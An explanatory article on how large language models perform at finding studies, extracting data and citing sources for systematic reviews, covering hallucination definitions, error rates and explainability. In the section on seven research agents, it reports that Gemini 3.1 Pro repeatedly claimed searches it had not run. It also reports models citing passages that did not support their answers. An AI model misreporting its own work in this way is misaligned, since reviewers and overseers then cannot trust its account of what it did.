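# Large language models for extracting evidence from scientific papers: hallucination and limited explainability

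## What data extraction involves and how its errors are counted

Evidence synthesis combines the findings of many studies on one question, using stated methods. Its strictest common form is the systematic review, and most clinical guidelines, from blood pressure targets to vaccination schedules, are based on work of this kind. A review takes a team of specialists months or years, so teams have started using large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for parts of the work. The models search for studies, copy data out of them and summarise them. But they sometimes make claims that are not in the papers, and nobody can fully explain how a model arrived at a given answer. How much either weakness limits their use depends on what counts as an error and how often people make errors in the same work.

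### The steps of a systematic review

A review team first writes a protocol that sets out its question, its methods and the kinds of study it will accept. The team then searches databases of published research, which can turn up tens of thousands of records, and screens them against the protocol's criteria until a handful remain. It extracts data from each remaining study and assesses the study's quality, meaning how far flaws in the methods could have distorted the result. Finally, it synthesizes the results, often in a meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of them. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) outlines these steps and adds that some of the evidence can be out of date by the time a team finishes.

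Data extraction is the step where someone records defined items from a study, such as sample size or number of deaths, in a structured table. For reviews of treatments, the most common fields cover the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome, according to *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (2023). Some items have to be calculated rather than copied, for instance when a paper gives a percentage and the review needs a count.

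Traditionally, two people do this work. According to Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) in *Collecting data*, a chapter of the handbook of the international review network Cochrane, the main reason is that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely catch extraction errors. Nothing about a wrong number in a table marks it as wrong. A second person also guards against one person's bias in choosing which data to record. Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies* requires at least two people to extract outcome data independently. For study characteristics, such as the setting, this is only "highly desirable". The two extractors then compare their tables. When they disagree, one of them has usually made a mistake, and they settle it by talking; harder cases go to a third person or to the study's authors. Many teams save effort by having one person extract the data and another check it.

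### How a language model reads a paper

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and then trained further to follow instructions. It produces an answer by predicting one token after another. For data extraction, software typically converts the paper's PDF into text, and the reviewer adds instructions, called a prompt, that define each item, along with a table or list of fields to fill. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) describes a pilot with ten trial reports and a definition for each of 16 items; the one for "first author" specified the last name with a capital first letter. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* used separate prompts for background characteristics and for clinical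 outcomes. The input is much longer than the output. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, each article with its prompt came to roughly 20,000 to 27,000 tokens, and each answer to between 163 and 626. Some systems give the model only part of the paper. The one in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first selects passages that seem relevant and gives the model only those, so a missing answer may come from the retrieval step and not from the model.

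### Four ways to get one result wrong

In an invented trial, researchers gave 120 people over 70 with heart failure a new drug and another 120 a placebo. After six months, 12 people on the drug and 30 on placebo had gone into hospital. The risk ratio, which is the risk in the drug group divided by the risk in the placebo group, is 0.40. After twelve months the counts were 34 and 41, but the reviewers need the six-month result.

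| Error | What the tool returns | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 9 admissions on the drug, a count that appears nowhere in the paper | The risk ratio becomes 0.30 |
| Misattribution | 30 admissions on the drug and 12 on placebo | The risk ratio becomes 2.50, and the drug looks harmful |
| Omission | "Not reported" | The trial drops out of the meta-analysis |
| Overgeneralisation | "The drug keeps people with heart failure out of hospital" | The claim now covers younger people and longer periods |

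Misattribution means recording a real value in the wrong place. If the tool puts the twelve-month counts in the six-month column, the risk ratio becomes 0.83, which makes an effective drug look nearly useless. A reader who searches the paper for "34" will find it, so a quick check that would expose a fabricated 9 can miss this error.

Human reviewers make the same mistakes as language models. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked the data in 201 published reviews of side effects against the original sources. One meta-analysis listed 482 people with heart failure in the treated group of a trial. The correct number was 68, and the 482 were people who had stopped treatment because of its toxicity. For another trial, the same meta-analysis gave 9 and 17 people with heart failure in the two groups. The trial's authors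 had reported only a total of 14 cardiac events, and Xu and colleagues could not work out where the 9 and 17 had come from. Most people would call those two numbers hallucinations if a language model had produced them. In 221 trials, review authors had entered zero events for an outcome that the trial's authors never reported.

Real errors are not always as easy to classify as the invented ones. The metabolic phenotyping researchers classified 164 model mistakes from screening, quality assessment and extraction, and several fitted more than one class. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, a test on orthopaedic studies, most of the problems were partly correct answers that lacked a detail such as a range. Such an omission counts as an error only if the review needs that detail. The models also misattributed some surgical techniques by confusing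 a patient's first surgery with the later revision.

### What counts as a hallucination

Broadly, a hallucination is model output that the source does not support, but researchers define the term differently. Gartlehner uses "hallucinated" only for made-up data. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports few errors that resembled hallucination, one of which was a randomised trial described as a simple before-and-after study. Most of the wrong information the tool inserted came from another part of the source paper, such as the number of people at the start of a study given as the number at follow-up, and the researchers did not class these errors as hallucination. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* uses a wider category that includes any methodological detail or outcome description the source does not explicitly report. *Using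 Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* lists "confabulations" under a separate heading from extraction errors.

In the invented trial, the statement "30 people on the drug went into hospital" swaps the two groups, so the paper doesn't support it. It is a hallucination if every unsupported statement counts as one, but an ordinary extraction error if only fabrications count, because the number 30 does appear in the paper. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate under the narrow definition and still produce a table full of wrong numbers. Two published rates are comparable only if they use the same definition.

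### Recall and precision

Researchers score a tool by comparing its output with a reference standard, a set of answers usually extracted by people. Suppose a paper contains 100 items that the review needs, and a tool returns 88 of them, 86 correctly. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of returned items that are correct, which is 86 out of 88, or 97.7%. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of needed items that the tool returned correctly, which is 86 out of 100, or 86%. Of the 14 items it missed or got wrong, 12 are omissions and two are wrong values. If one wrong value is a fabrication and the other a misattribution, the hallucination rate among returned items is 1.1% on the narrow definition, which counts only the fabrication, and 2.3% on the wide one, which counts both.

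Precision alone can make a tool look better than it is, because leaving difficult fields blank doesn't lower it. Recall ignores fields for which the paper has no answer. If the form had 20 more fields of this kind and the tool invented values for five of them, recall would stay at 86%, but precision would drop to 86 out of 93, or 92.5%. Many researchers also report accuracy, the share of all fields that the tool handled correctly, including those it rightly left blank. In this example, accuracy would be 101 out of 120, or 84.2%, compared with 88.3% if the tool had invented nothing. A test can detect such fabrication only if the form has enough fields with no answer in the paper. Gartlehner's pilot had only 3 out of 160, which he lists among its limitations.

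None of these measures accounts for how much an error matters, so researchers also identify major errors, which could change a review's conclusion if left uncorrected. A rounding error in a standard deviation is minor, but miscounting by one can be major when events are rare. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial with two deaths in the treated group and one in an equally large control group. Recording the two deaths as one would lower the relative risk from 2 to 1.

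### How often people get it wrong

Tahmasebi and colleagues write that around 15% of extracted data items contain errors, most of them minor, such as rounding mistakes. They cite Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, for this figure. That paper reviews six earlier studies, which counted different things, and gives no overall figure of 15%. Gøtzsche and colleagues checked two random trials from each of 27 meta-analyses and found errors in the data for at least one of the two trials in 63% of the meta-analyses. Carroll and colleagues compared reviews that had covered the same eight studies, treated their own review as correct, and found error rates between 8% and 42%, depending on the outcome and the review. Jones and colleagues found errors in about half of the Cochrane reviews they examined.

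The nearest match to 15% comes from Horton and colleagues, who compared extractors with different amounts of experience. Median rates of inaccurate values ran from 13.6% to 15.7%, and omissions added another 10.0% to 12.1%, bringing the total to about a quarter. If the 15% comes from this study, it excludes omissions, and it would be unfair to compare it with a model's total error rate. These figures also get misquoted. Gartlehner's slides cite Mathes and colleagues for the statement that up to 63% of studies in systematic reviews have an extraction error, but the 63% refers to meta-analyses.

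*A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) gives better support for the 15%. Twenty-six pairs of people each extracted data from six articles. The error rate was 15% when both members of a pair worked independently and then settled their differences, 16% when one extracted and the other checked, and 17% when the pair used software that linked each item to its place in the article. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) found a somewhat lower rate in six ongoing reviews, where human-only teams got 11.0% of items wrong, most often by missing them. In Gartlehner's earlier pilot, comparison with the model's output exposed 21 minor errors among the 160 human extractions that made up the reference standard, or 13%. A figure between 10% and 17% therefore seems reasonable for items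 that two people have handled, though the studies used different papers and different rules.

Error rates are much higher when counted by trial or by review than by item, because one wrong item makes the whole trial or review count as wrong. A trial usually contributes four numbers to a meta-analysis of events: the number of events and the number of participants in each of two groups. If each number had an independent 15% chance of being wrong, 48% of trials would contain at least one error. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues had 100 participants extract side-effect data from trials. Study-level error rates were about 65% for drug trials and 60% for others, and about 45% and 40% after cross-checking. Xu and colleagues could not reproduce the data for 17.0% of 10,386 trials, and those errors affected 66.8% of the meta-analyses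 and 85.1% of the reviews.

A second person clearly helps, but many errors remain. How the two people divide the work matters less. In a small comparison that Mathes and colleagues include, Buscemi and colleagues found fewer errors when two people extracted the data independently than when one extracted it and the other checked it, but the two methods differed by only one percentage point in the larger 2019 trial.

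The evidence largely supports the claim that most errors are minor. In the 2025 study, 2.7% of human-extracted items were major errors, about a quarter of all incorrect items. Mathes and colleagues concluded that extraction errors have only a moderate effect on reviews' results. The claim is harder to support for side effects, because the counts are small. When Xu and colleagues corrected the data in 288 meta-analyses, the direction of the effect changed in 10 of them and statistical significance changed in 19.

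### Three meanings of "explaining" an answer

Reviewers who ask for an explanation of an extracted value may want its provenance, which is a record of where the value came from, such as a quotation or a table cell. Reviewers have long kept such records for human extraction. Li and colleagues describe the extraction form as the historical record of where a review's data came from, and they advise extractors to quote the source directly wherever an item requires judgement. In the invented trial, the provenance of the 12 admissions is the table cell for the drug group at six months.

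A reviewer may instead want reasons, which a model will generate on request. For example, the output might explain that the six-month count was used because the review defines its outcome at six months. Some prompts include a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to elicit reasoning before the answer. The model generates these reasons by the same token-by-token prediction as the answer, and they can be plausible but false.

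In the strictest sense, an explanation describes which parts of the input and which computations in the network led the model to answer "12" and not "34". Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually caused the answer. A model can point to the right table cell and still give an untrue account of how it chose the number. The cell is enough to check the 12, but the cause matters for predicting whether the same model will pick the right column in the next paper.

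## Missed papers and invented references when a model searches the literature

If the search misses a trial, the trial never enters the extraction table, and even two careful extractors will never notice. An extraction error is easier to catch because it leaves a row that someone can check. Using a language model to search adds a second problem, because the model may invent references to papers that don't exist. How often it does this depends largely on where it gets its references.

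### Memory, search tools and research agents

If a reviewer asks a chatbot with no search tool for trials of a heart failure drug, the model answers from memory, meaning the patterns it learned in training. If it has a search tool, the model writes a query, and software runs the query on the web or in a database and adds the results to the model's input before it answers. A research agent, which companies often sell as "deep research", repeatedly searches and opens pages, using what it finds to choose the next search, and then writes a report with references.

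A model that works from memory, without looking papers up, predicts a reference token by token, like any other text, and the rigid format of references makes them easy to imitate. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model combines author names, journals and technical terms that often occur together in a field. The most probable tokens usually produce the correct reference for a famous paper, because it appears so often in the training text, but they may produce a plausible but false one for an obscure paper.

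The results in *GhostCite* fit this account. The researchers asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science, then searched for the titles in databases and on the web. The share of references without a match ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's, with GPT-5 at 51%. It also rose with the date on the reference, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025, partly because a model's training data doesn't include papers published after it was collected. Each prompt demanded 10, 20 or 30 references, even if the model could recall only a few real ones, so models may invent fewer in ordinary use. GPT-4o also invented more references on less familiar medical topics. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, the invented share was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder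 and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

An early test on systematic reviews also measured the models' memory. Chelli and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard (the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini) the inclusion criteria of 11 reviews about the shoulder's rotator cuff. The hallucination rates were 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Bard. Of the 109 papers in the original reviews, GPT-3.5 named 13, GPT-4 named 15 and Bard none. The paper gives a total of 471 references, but the three models produced only 362, so the total apparently includes the 109 from the reviews. Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, point out that no model in this test searched anything. The results are dated and are poor evidence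 about tools that do search.

### What a search tool changes

With search results in its input, a model can copy a reference instead of writing one from memory. That should reduce invented references, but only if the model searches and uses only what the search returns. In *GhostCite*, turning on web search together with step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect across models. Some models also use web addresses from memory when they could search. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of agents on financial questions, reports that 26.7% of the pages Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on sites that no earlier search had returned. Across the models, such addresses failed more often than those found by searching, sometimes because the page did not exist.

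Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that older models cited. They counted an address as hallucinated if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had never saved a copy. By this definition, eight models with a search tool invented 4.8% of their addresses and two research agents invented 10.7%. Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models, so the results do not show that agents in general invent more.

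Even a model that invents nothing can miss most of the relevant papers. It can only use what its queries return, and it may stop after a few queries. A systematic review's search combines many synonyms for each concept, and people screen everything it returns. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* tested three modes of GPT-5, including its agent and deep research modes, on a preliminary search. None invented a reference, but each found only two relevant reviews in PubMed, where human reviewers had found eight.

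### Seven research agents look for 19 papers

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of agents. The researchers started from a 2006 review that drew on 19 primary papers about how strongly calcium binds to troponin C, a heart muscle protein. They gave seven agents the same prompt five times each, asking for up to 20 primary papers published before 2005, and then checked every reference by hand.

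Claude Opus 4.8 did best, recovering 53.7% of the 19 papers on average, or about ten. GPT-5.5 recovered 38.9%, and Edison, a specialised literature agent, 29.5%. Results varied from run to run. Opus found 37% of the papers in its worst run and 74% in its best, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 5%, a single paper, to 37%. A reviewer who ran an agent only once could not tell whether the run was good or bad.

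Five of the seven agents invented no references, while Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of its 60 (45%) and GLM-5.2 invented 20 of its 69 (29%). Inventing none is less impressive when an agent returns few references. Mistral's agent returned 4.4 per run, so it could have recovered at most about a quarter of the papers, even if every reference had matched one of them. An agent's own account of its search isn't reliable evidence either. In another part of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly reported searches that it had not run.

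This is one narrow topic with old papers. The 2006 review may have missed some of them, and an agent that found those would have got no credit. The models are also no longer the newest. Opus 5 was already out, but Romanov and colleagues could not run it within their usage limits. Still, low recall is common. Clark and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found that searches with language models recovered only 4% to 32% of relevant studies.

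*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a promising agent-like pipeline that reads a whole paper, searches for related work and then follows the reference lists of what it finds. Its recall was about ten times that of a plain database query. The paper also questions the usual practice of measuring recall against the references that human authors chose, because a language model acting as judge rated only 51% of those references as at least moderately relevant. That criticism applies less to systematic reviews, where authors select studies by stated criteria.

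### How much paywalls explain

Romanov and colleagues suggest that limited access to papers may have lowered recall. Without a subscription, an agent typically sees only a paper's title and abstract, so it can't follow up the paper's references. The abstract also may not show that the paper is relevant if the measurement appears only in a table. A review team can find the same record in a database and get the full text through a library. The agents still found some paywalled papers, which made up 37% of the real papers they cited. The researchers did not repeat the test with full access, so the size of the effect is unknown.

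A study of Elicit, a commercial research assistant, suggests that paywalls are a minor part of the problem. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, gave Elicit the questions from four existing reviews. Elicit selects the 500 papers it rates most relevant from a database of 126 million, then screens them against the review's criteria.

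| Review | Recall, conventional search | Recall, Elicit | Precision, conventional search | Precision, Elicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 96.6% | 27.6% | 14.7% | 42.1% |
| Physical activity | 98.0% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 43.3% |
| Fertility treatment | 92.3% | 69.2% | 13.8% | 46.2% |
| Breast reconstruction | 91.1% | 35.6% | 0.7% | 35.6% |

Across the four reviews, 91 eligible papers were missing from Elicit's 500. Of these, 51 were in its database and free to read, 25 were in the database but not free, and 15 were not in the database. Paywalls can therefore explain at most 25 of the 91. Most were missed because of the way Elicit ranks papers, which Lau and Golder found less transparent and harder to reproduce than a conventional search. Elicit selected another 34 eligible papers but rejected them at screening.

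The comparison favours the conventional searches because the list of eligible papers came mostly from those searches. Elicit still found 11 eligible studies that the conventional searches had missed, several of them from journals outside the main medical databases. The tests date from early 2025, and Elicit has changed since.

### Invented, garbled and unsupportive references

A reference can fail in three ways: the paper doesn't exist, the paper is real but the details are wrong, or the paper is real and correctly described but doesn't support the claim attached to it. Researchers draw the line between the first two in different places. Chelli and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated if any two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so a real paper cited with the wrong first author and year counted too. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education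 papers, describes a reference with a real title and the right venue, but a list of authors who had never published together that year. The audit counted it as hallucinated, although a check that matched only titles would have accepted it.

Garbled references can be more common than invented ones. Of the 60 references Qwen3.7-Plus gave, 27 were invented, 31 cited real papers with a wrong author, year or journal, and 2 were correct. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, 15 of 45 references could not be traced, 19 were real but had errors, and 11 were correct. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* ran a much larger test on orthopaedic guidelines and reports that 7.1% of 2,736 references were invented and fewer than half were entirely correct. A garbled reference usually only wastes a reviewer's time, because the reviewer can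 still find the paper. A working link is weak evidence that a reference is real. Of the DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers) that GPT-4o gave with invented mental health references, 64% led to real papers on unrelated subjects.

References that don't support the claim are harder to catch, since someone has to read the paper. *Cited but Unused* (2026) shows one way they arise. The researchers gave small open models passages in which they had replaced a value, so a model that gave the original value must have answered from memory. The models cited a passage for these answers almost as often as for others (89% to 100% of the time for the four larger models), and the cited passage always contained something different. These models are far smaller than the ones in commercial agents, so the result establishes the mechanism but not how often it occurs in those agents.

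People also cite sources that do not support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked claims in medical texts against the sources cited for them. In 16.9% of cases the source did not fully support the claim, and in 8.0% the mismatch was serious. The texts date from 1984 to 2022, so almost none of these errors can have come from chatbots. A fair test of an agent would compare its rate of unsupportive references with these figures rather than with zero.

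### Invented references in published papers

Invented references have also entered the literature that reviewers search. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, reports 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Some are already in systematic reviews, and publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers.

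*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher estimates, with 146,932 invented references in 2025 across four archives and 8,140 in August of that year in PubMed Central alone. The August figure is twice the *Lancet* total for more than three years of papers from the same archive. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two studies and shows that their methods explain much of the gap. The *Lancet* team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it could not catch invented references without one. Zhao's team counted titles it could not find anywhere and subtracted the rate from before chatbots existed, which gives an estimate for the whole literature but does not identify individual fakes. The *Lancet* figure is probably much too low. Neither team proves that a language model wrote any particular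 reference, though the timing makes models the most likely main cause.

Peer review removes few invented references. When Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the untraceable references were still there. Automatic checkers help, but they raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references, of which 33 were faulty. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones.

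### A database search or an agent

A conventional search returns far too many records. The breast reconstruction review screened 6,308 to find 41 eligible publications. But its search strategy was written down, so a librarian could criticise it, anyone could run it again, and a reader could see if it lacked a synonym.

An agent's list of papers is short and mostly plausible, which makes its failures easy to misjudge. Invented references attract the most attention, but the team discovers them when it tries to obtain the papers, as it must before extracting data. A missing trial can go unnoticed because the report reads just as well without it and the meta-analysis still produces a result from the remaining trials. Running the agent again may find more papers, but both runs can miss the same one.

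A team can also have a model write a search and then run it in a database. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), searches drafted this way found an average of 87% of the included studies across 81 reviews. They found every study in 62 reviews and none in three. With a different description of the review questions, the average was only 62%, so a person still has to check the draft. They can do this by reading it, and a test on a few papers the team already knows would expose a search that finds nothing. When one missing trial could change the answer, a database search remains the safer main method, and an agent can look for studies it missed.

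## Extracting fields and numbers from a paper

Before a model can extract anything, it needs the full text. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked AI tools to find 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 42 of them on the open web and 82 once it had a university library login. Access mattered much more here than in the study of Elicit, probably because many of the articles mention the phrase only in their full text. Once a model has the right papers, its accuracy depends mostly on what the reviewers ask for. A good model nearly always gets the publication year right, but it is much less reliable on the number of deaths in one group at one time point.

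Romanov and colleagues quote a review of the first tests of such tools, in which the tools extracted 4% to 31% of items incorrectly. People get roughly 10% to 17% wrong. Because that is in the middle of the tools' range, an overall error rate doesn't help much in deciding which items to give to a model. Studies that score each kind of item separately are more useful.

### Background items and outcomes in 36 sepsis studies

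*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* is one of the most detailed comparisons. In spring 2024, the researchers gave three models 36 studies from the work on a Japanese guideline for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They asked for 14 background items per study, such as the design and the patients' characteristics, and 208 outcome values in total, such as numbers of deaths. They ran the whole extraction three times.

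| Model | Background items without error | Outcome items without error | Same background output in each session | Same outcome output in each session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 76.3% | 44.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% | 89.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% | 91.3% | 56.9% |

Part of the gap between background and outcomes comes from how the items were marked. A background item counted as error-free if about 80% of its content was correct, but an outcome number had to be right. The marking is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because all three models were also much less consistent across sessions on outcomes.

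Missing or incorrect data made up 91.4% of the errors. In the first session, with the basic prompt, the three models together omitted 224 outcome values, got 17 wrong and fabricated 5. For background items, they had 74 omissions, 64 incorrect entries and 14 fabrications, 11 of them from Gemini. In total, 19 of 2,136 items were fabricated, just under 1%. Even so, that averages about six fabricated entries per model in a review of this size. The "incorrect" class includes both misreadings and values from the wrong group or time point, so these counts don't show how common misattribution was.

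The researchers also tried two changes to the prompt. Telling the models to think step by step made little difference. Asking Gemini to look for problems in its first answer and improve it raised its share of error-free outcomes from 27.8% to 63.0%, though both figures have very wide margins of error. In the first session, however, ChatGPT-4o and Claude omitted more outcome values with this request than without it (77 versus 62 for ChatGPT-4o, and 41 versus 26 for Claude).

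### Text, numbers and blank fields

Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, built a system that fills in a review's form without human help. They developed it on 290 trials of a talking therapy for insomnia and tested it on five newer trials. With OpenAI's o3 model, accuracy was 81.7% for text items, such as country or study design, and 74.2% for numbers. The older GPT-4o scored 68.8% and 60.4%. Five trials is a very small test, and the marking was again more lenient for text, which only had to mean the same as the reference standard, while numbers had to match exactly.

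In this test, wrong values were more common than omissions. The o3 version returned the correct value for 74.9% of the fields the review needed, a wrong value for 18.6%, and no value for 6.5%. The sepsis models, by contrast, left most of their missed outcomes blank. Which error is more common depends on the system as well as the papers, so a team can't assume that a tool will leave a field blank when the answer is hard to find.

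A second experiment in the same study shows that correcting one kind of error can easily cause another. The researchers asked GPT-4o for four fields at a time instead of the whole form. Whenever the model found no data for a field, they asked about that field again on its own. This raised accuracy from 84.4% to 96.3% on the ten trials from Gartlehner's pilot, but lowered it from 72.3% to 54.9% on the insomnia trials.

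The difference came from fields that should have stayed blank. Gartlehner's form had almost none, so asking again could only help. The insomnia form had many, and GPT-4o correctly left 70.4% of them blank when it filled in the whole form at once, but only 2.8% when the system kept asking. Some of the extra values may not be fabrications, since the model may have found real data that the reviewers did not want. But the 96.3% figure alone does not show that the method fills in nearly every field that should be blank.

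### Fields with more than one defensible answer

Some items, such as a paper's limitations, have no single correct wording. Limitations may fill a paragraph or be scattered across the discussion, and two careful readers would list them differently. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 888 papers about automating literature reviews. They compared six fields, from publication year to stated limitations.

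The best model for extracting the year was 97% accurate. For the next three fields, a paper could have several labels, so the researchers divided the number of labels that the model and the reference standard shared by the number that appeared in either. The best scores were 0.70 for the scientific domain, 0.61 for the stage of the review that the paper automates and 0.37 for the computational approach. The last score is only slightly above the 0.33 that a model would get by returning one of two correct labels and one wrong one.

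Results were worst for the two open-ended fields. No model recovered more than 30% of the evidence on how well a method had worked, or more than 25% of the limitations. One model reached 92% precision on the evaluation evidence but found only about 1% of it. The models are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and another language model judged the open-ended answers, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how well today's best commercial models would do. Some of the failures were unrelated to understanding a paper. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters got only 12% of publication years right, while the later Llama 3.3, which is the same size, got 97%, probably because the older model couldn't take a whole paper as input.

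High precision with low recall also occurs outside open-ended fields and with larger models. *MetaRigor* (2026) compares several AI systems for meta-analysis, including Manalyzer, which extracted data with 98.4% precision but only 32.3% recall. Someone spot-checking its table would find almost no mistakes, although two thirds of the data would be missing. Many researchers therefore report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Manalyzer's would be 49%, compared with a plain average of 65%. Low recall is not inevitable, since the *MetaRigor* system itself had a recall of 87.2% and an F1 score of 86.3%.

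Fields are also harder to extract when more than one choice can apply. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) used data from a review of 536 computer simulations of COVID-19. Models were more accurate on single-choice fields than on those that allowed several choices, such as the main disciplines involved.

Newer models can make the opposite mistake and include too much. Al Kalbani and colleagues also gave all 102 weather articles to three tools and asked how important the Spanish plume was to each article. In the published review, 18 articles discuss it in substance and 84 only mention it in passing. The tools, which included Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, all identified the 18 substantial discussions (100% recall). But they also classed between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial, so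 precision was about 35% for the best tool and 21% for the worst.

People are also an imperfect standard for judgements like this. In a separate test, Romanov and colleagues asked two scientists whether ten papers on lab-grown brain tissue met 23 reporting criteria, and the two agreed on 79.1% of the answers. Seven models agreed with the scientists 81.1% of the time on average. A model that disagrees with one expert on a fifth of such items may therefore be doing no worse than a second expert would.

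### Newer models on 18 calcium-binding papers

Romanov and colleagues also tested extraction without the search. They gave seven models 18 of the papers on calcium and troponin C and a detailed prompt written by an expert, and ran each paper five times. For each of the 39 relevant measurements in the papers, the models had to return two binding constants and five facts about the experiment: species, temperature, protein preparation, measurement method and magnesium concentration.

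GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of these items right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 90.6%. The other four models averaged 86.4%. Having the right paper made far more difference than having the best model, since the best research agent in the same study got only 39.9% of its items right when it had to find the papers itself.

On average, the seven models extracted the two binding constants correctly in 99.0% and 99.8% of cases, but the protein preparation in only 80.7%. The scores for the constants partly reflect the method, because the researchers matched each row of model output to a row of the reference standard by its constants. In their comparison by model, the average for the constants was lower, at 97.1% for the top three models and 93.0% for the others, but the gap between the constants and the preparation was still large.

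This looks like the reverse of the insomnia result, where numbers were harder to extract than text. Difficulty probably depends more on how many similar candidates a paper contains than on whether the field is a number or text. An insomnia trial may report scores on several scales, for several groups, at several time points, giving a model many plausible numbers to choose from. In a calcium-binding paper, the constants stand out, but the paper may describe more than one preparation.

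The models also returned a lot of data that the review didn't need. For every entry in the reference standard, Claude Opus 4.7 produced 1.9 surplus entries, GPT-5.5 produced 2.7 and Kimi K2.6 produced 3.6. GPT-5.5 therefore returned roughly 105 surplus rows along with the 39 that the review needed. The surplus rows contained real data from the papers, so they are neither fabrications nor misattributions. But a person has to pick out the rows the review needs, and a tired reviewer can choose the wrong one even when every row is accurate.

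### A right number with the wrong context

Accuracy varied widely between papers, so a model with a good average can still do badly on a particular paper. On a 1987 paper by Hofmann and Fuchs, the seven models averaged only 62.4%. Kimi K2.6, one of the weaker models overall, got 94.3% of the items right on this paper, and Claude Opus 4.7 got none right. On another 1987 paper, by Pan and Solaro, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.1%.

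The three hardest papers shared several problems. They measured binding in muscle fibres or in the filaments inside them, at more than one magnesium concentration. The same constant could appear twice because the scientists had measured it by two methods, and the value the review needed was in the text while the tables listed others. Sometimes the model had to calculate the constant. Two papers existed only as scanned images, and the software that converted them into text garbled the exponents. If 10⁶ turns into 106, for example, the value is more than 9,000 times too small.

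A model can copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong experimental condition. The dissociation constant, for example, is the calcium concentration at which half of the binding sites are full, so a higher constant means weaker binding. Magnesium can occupy some of the same sites, which makes calcium appear to bind more weakly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper reports a constant of 1.0 micromolar in muscle fibres at low magnesium and 2.5 micromolar at high magnesium. A model returns 2.5 micromolar and labels it "muscle fibres, low magnesium".

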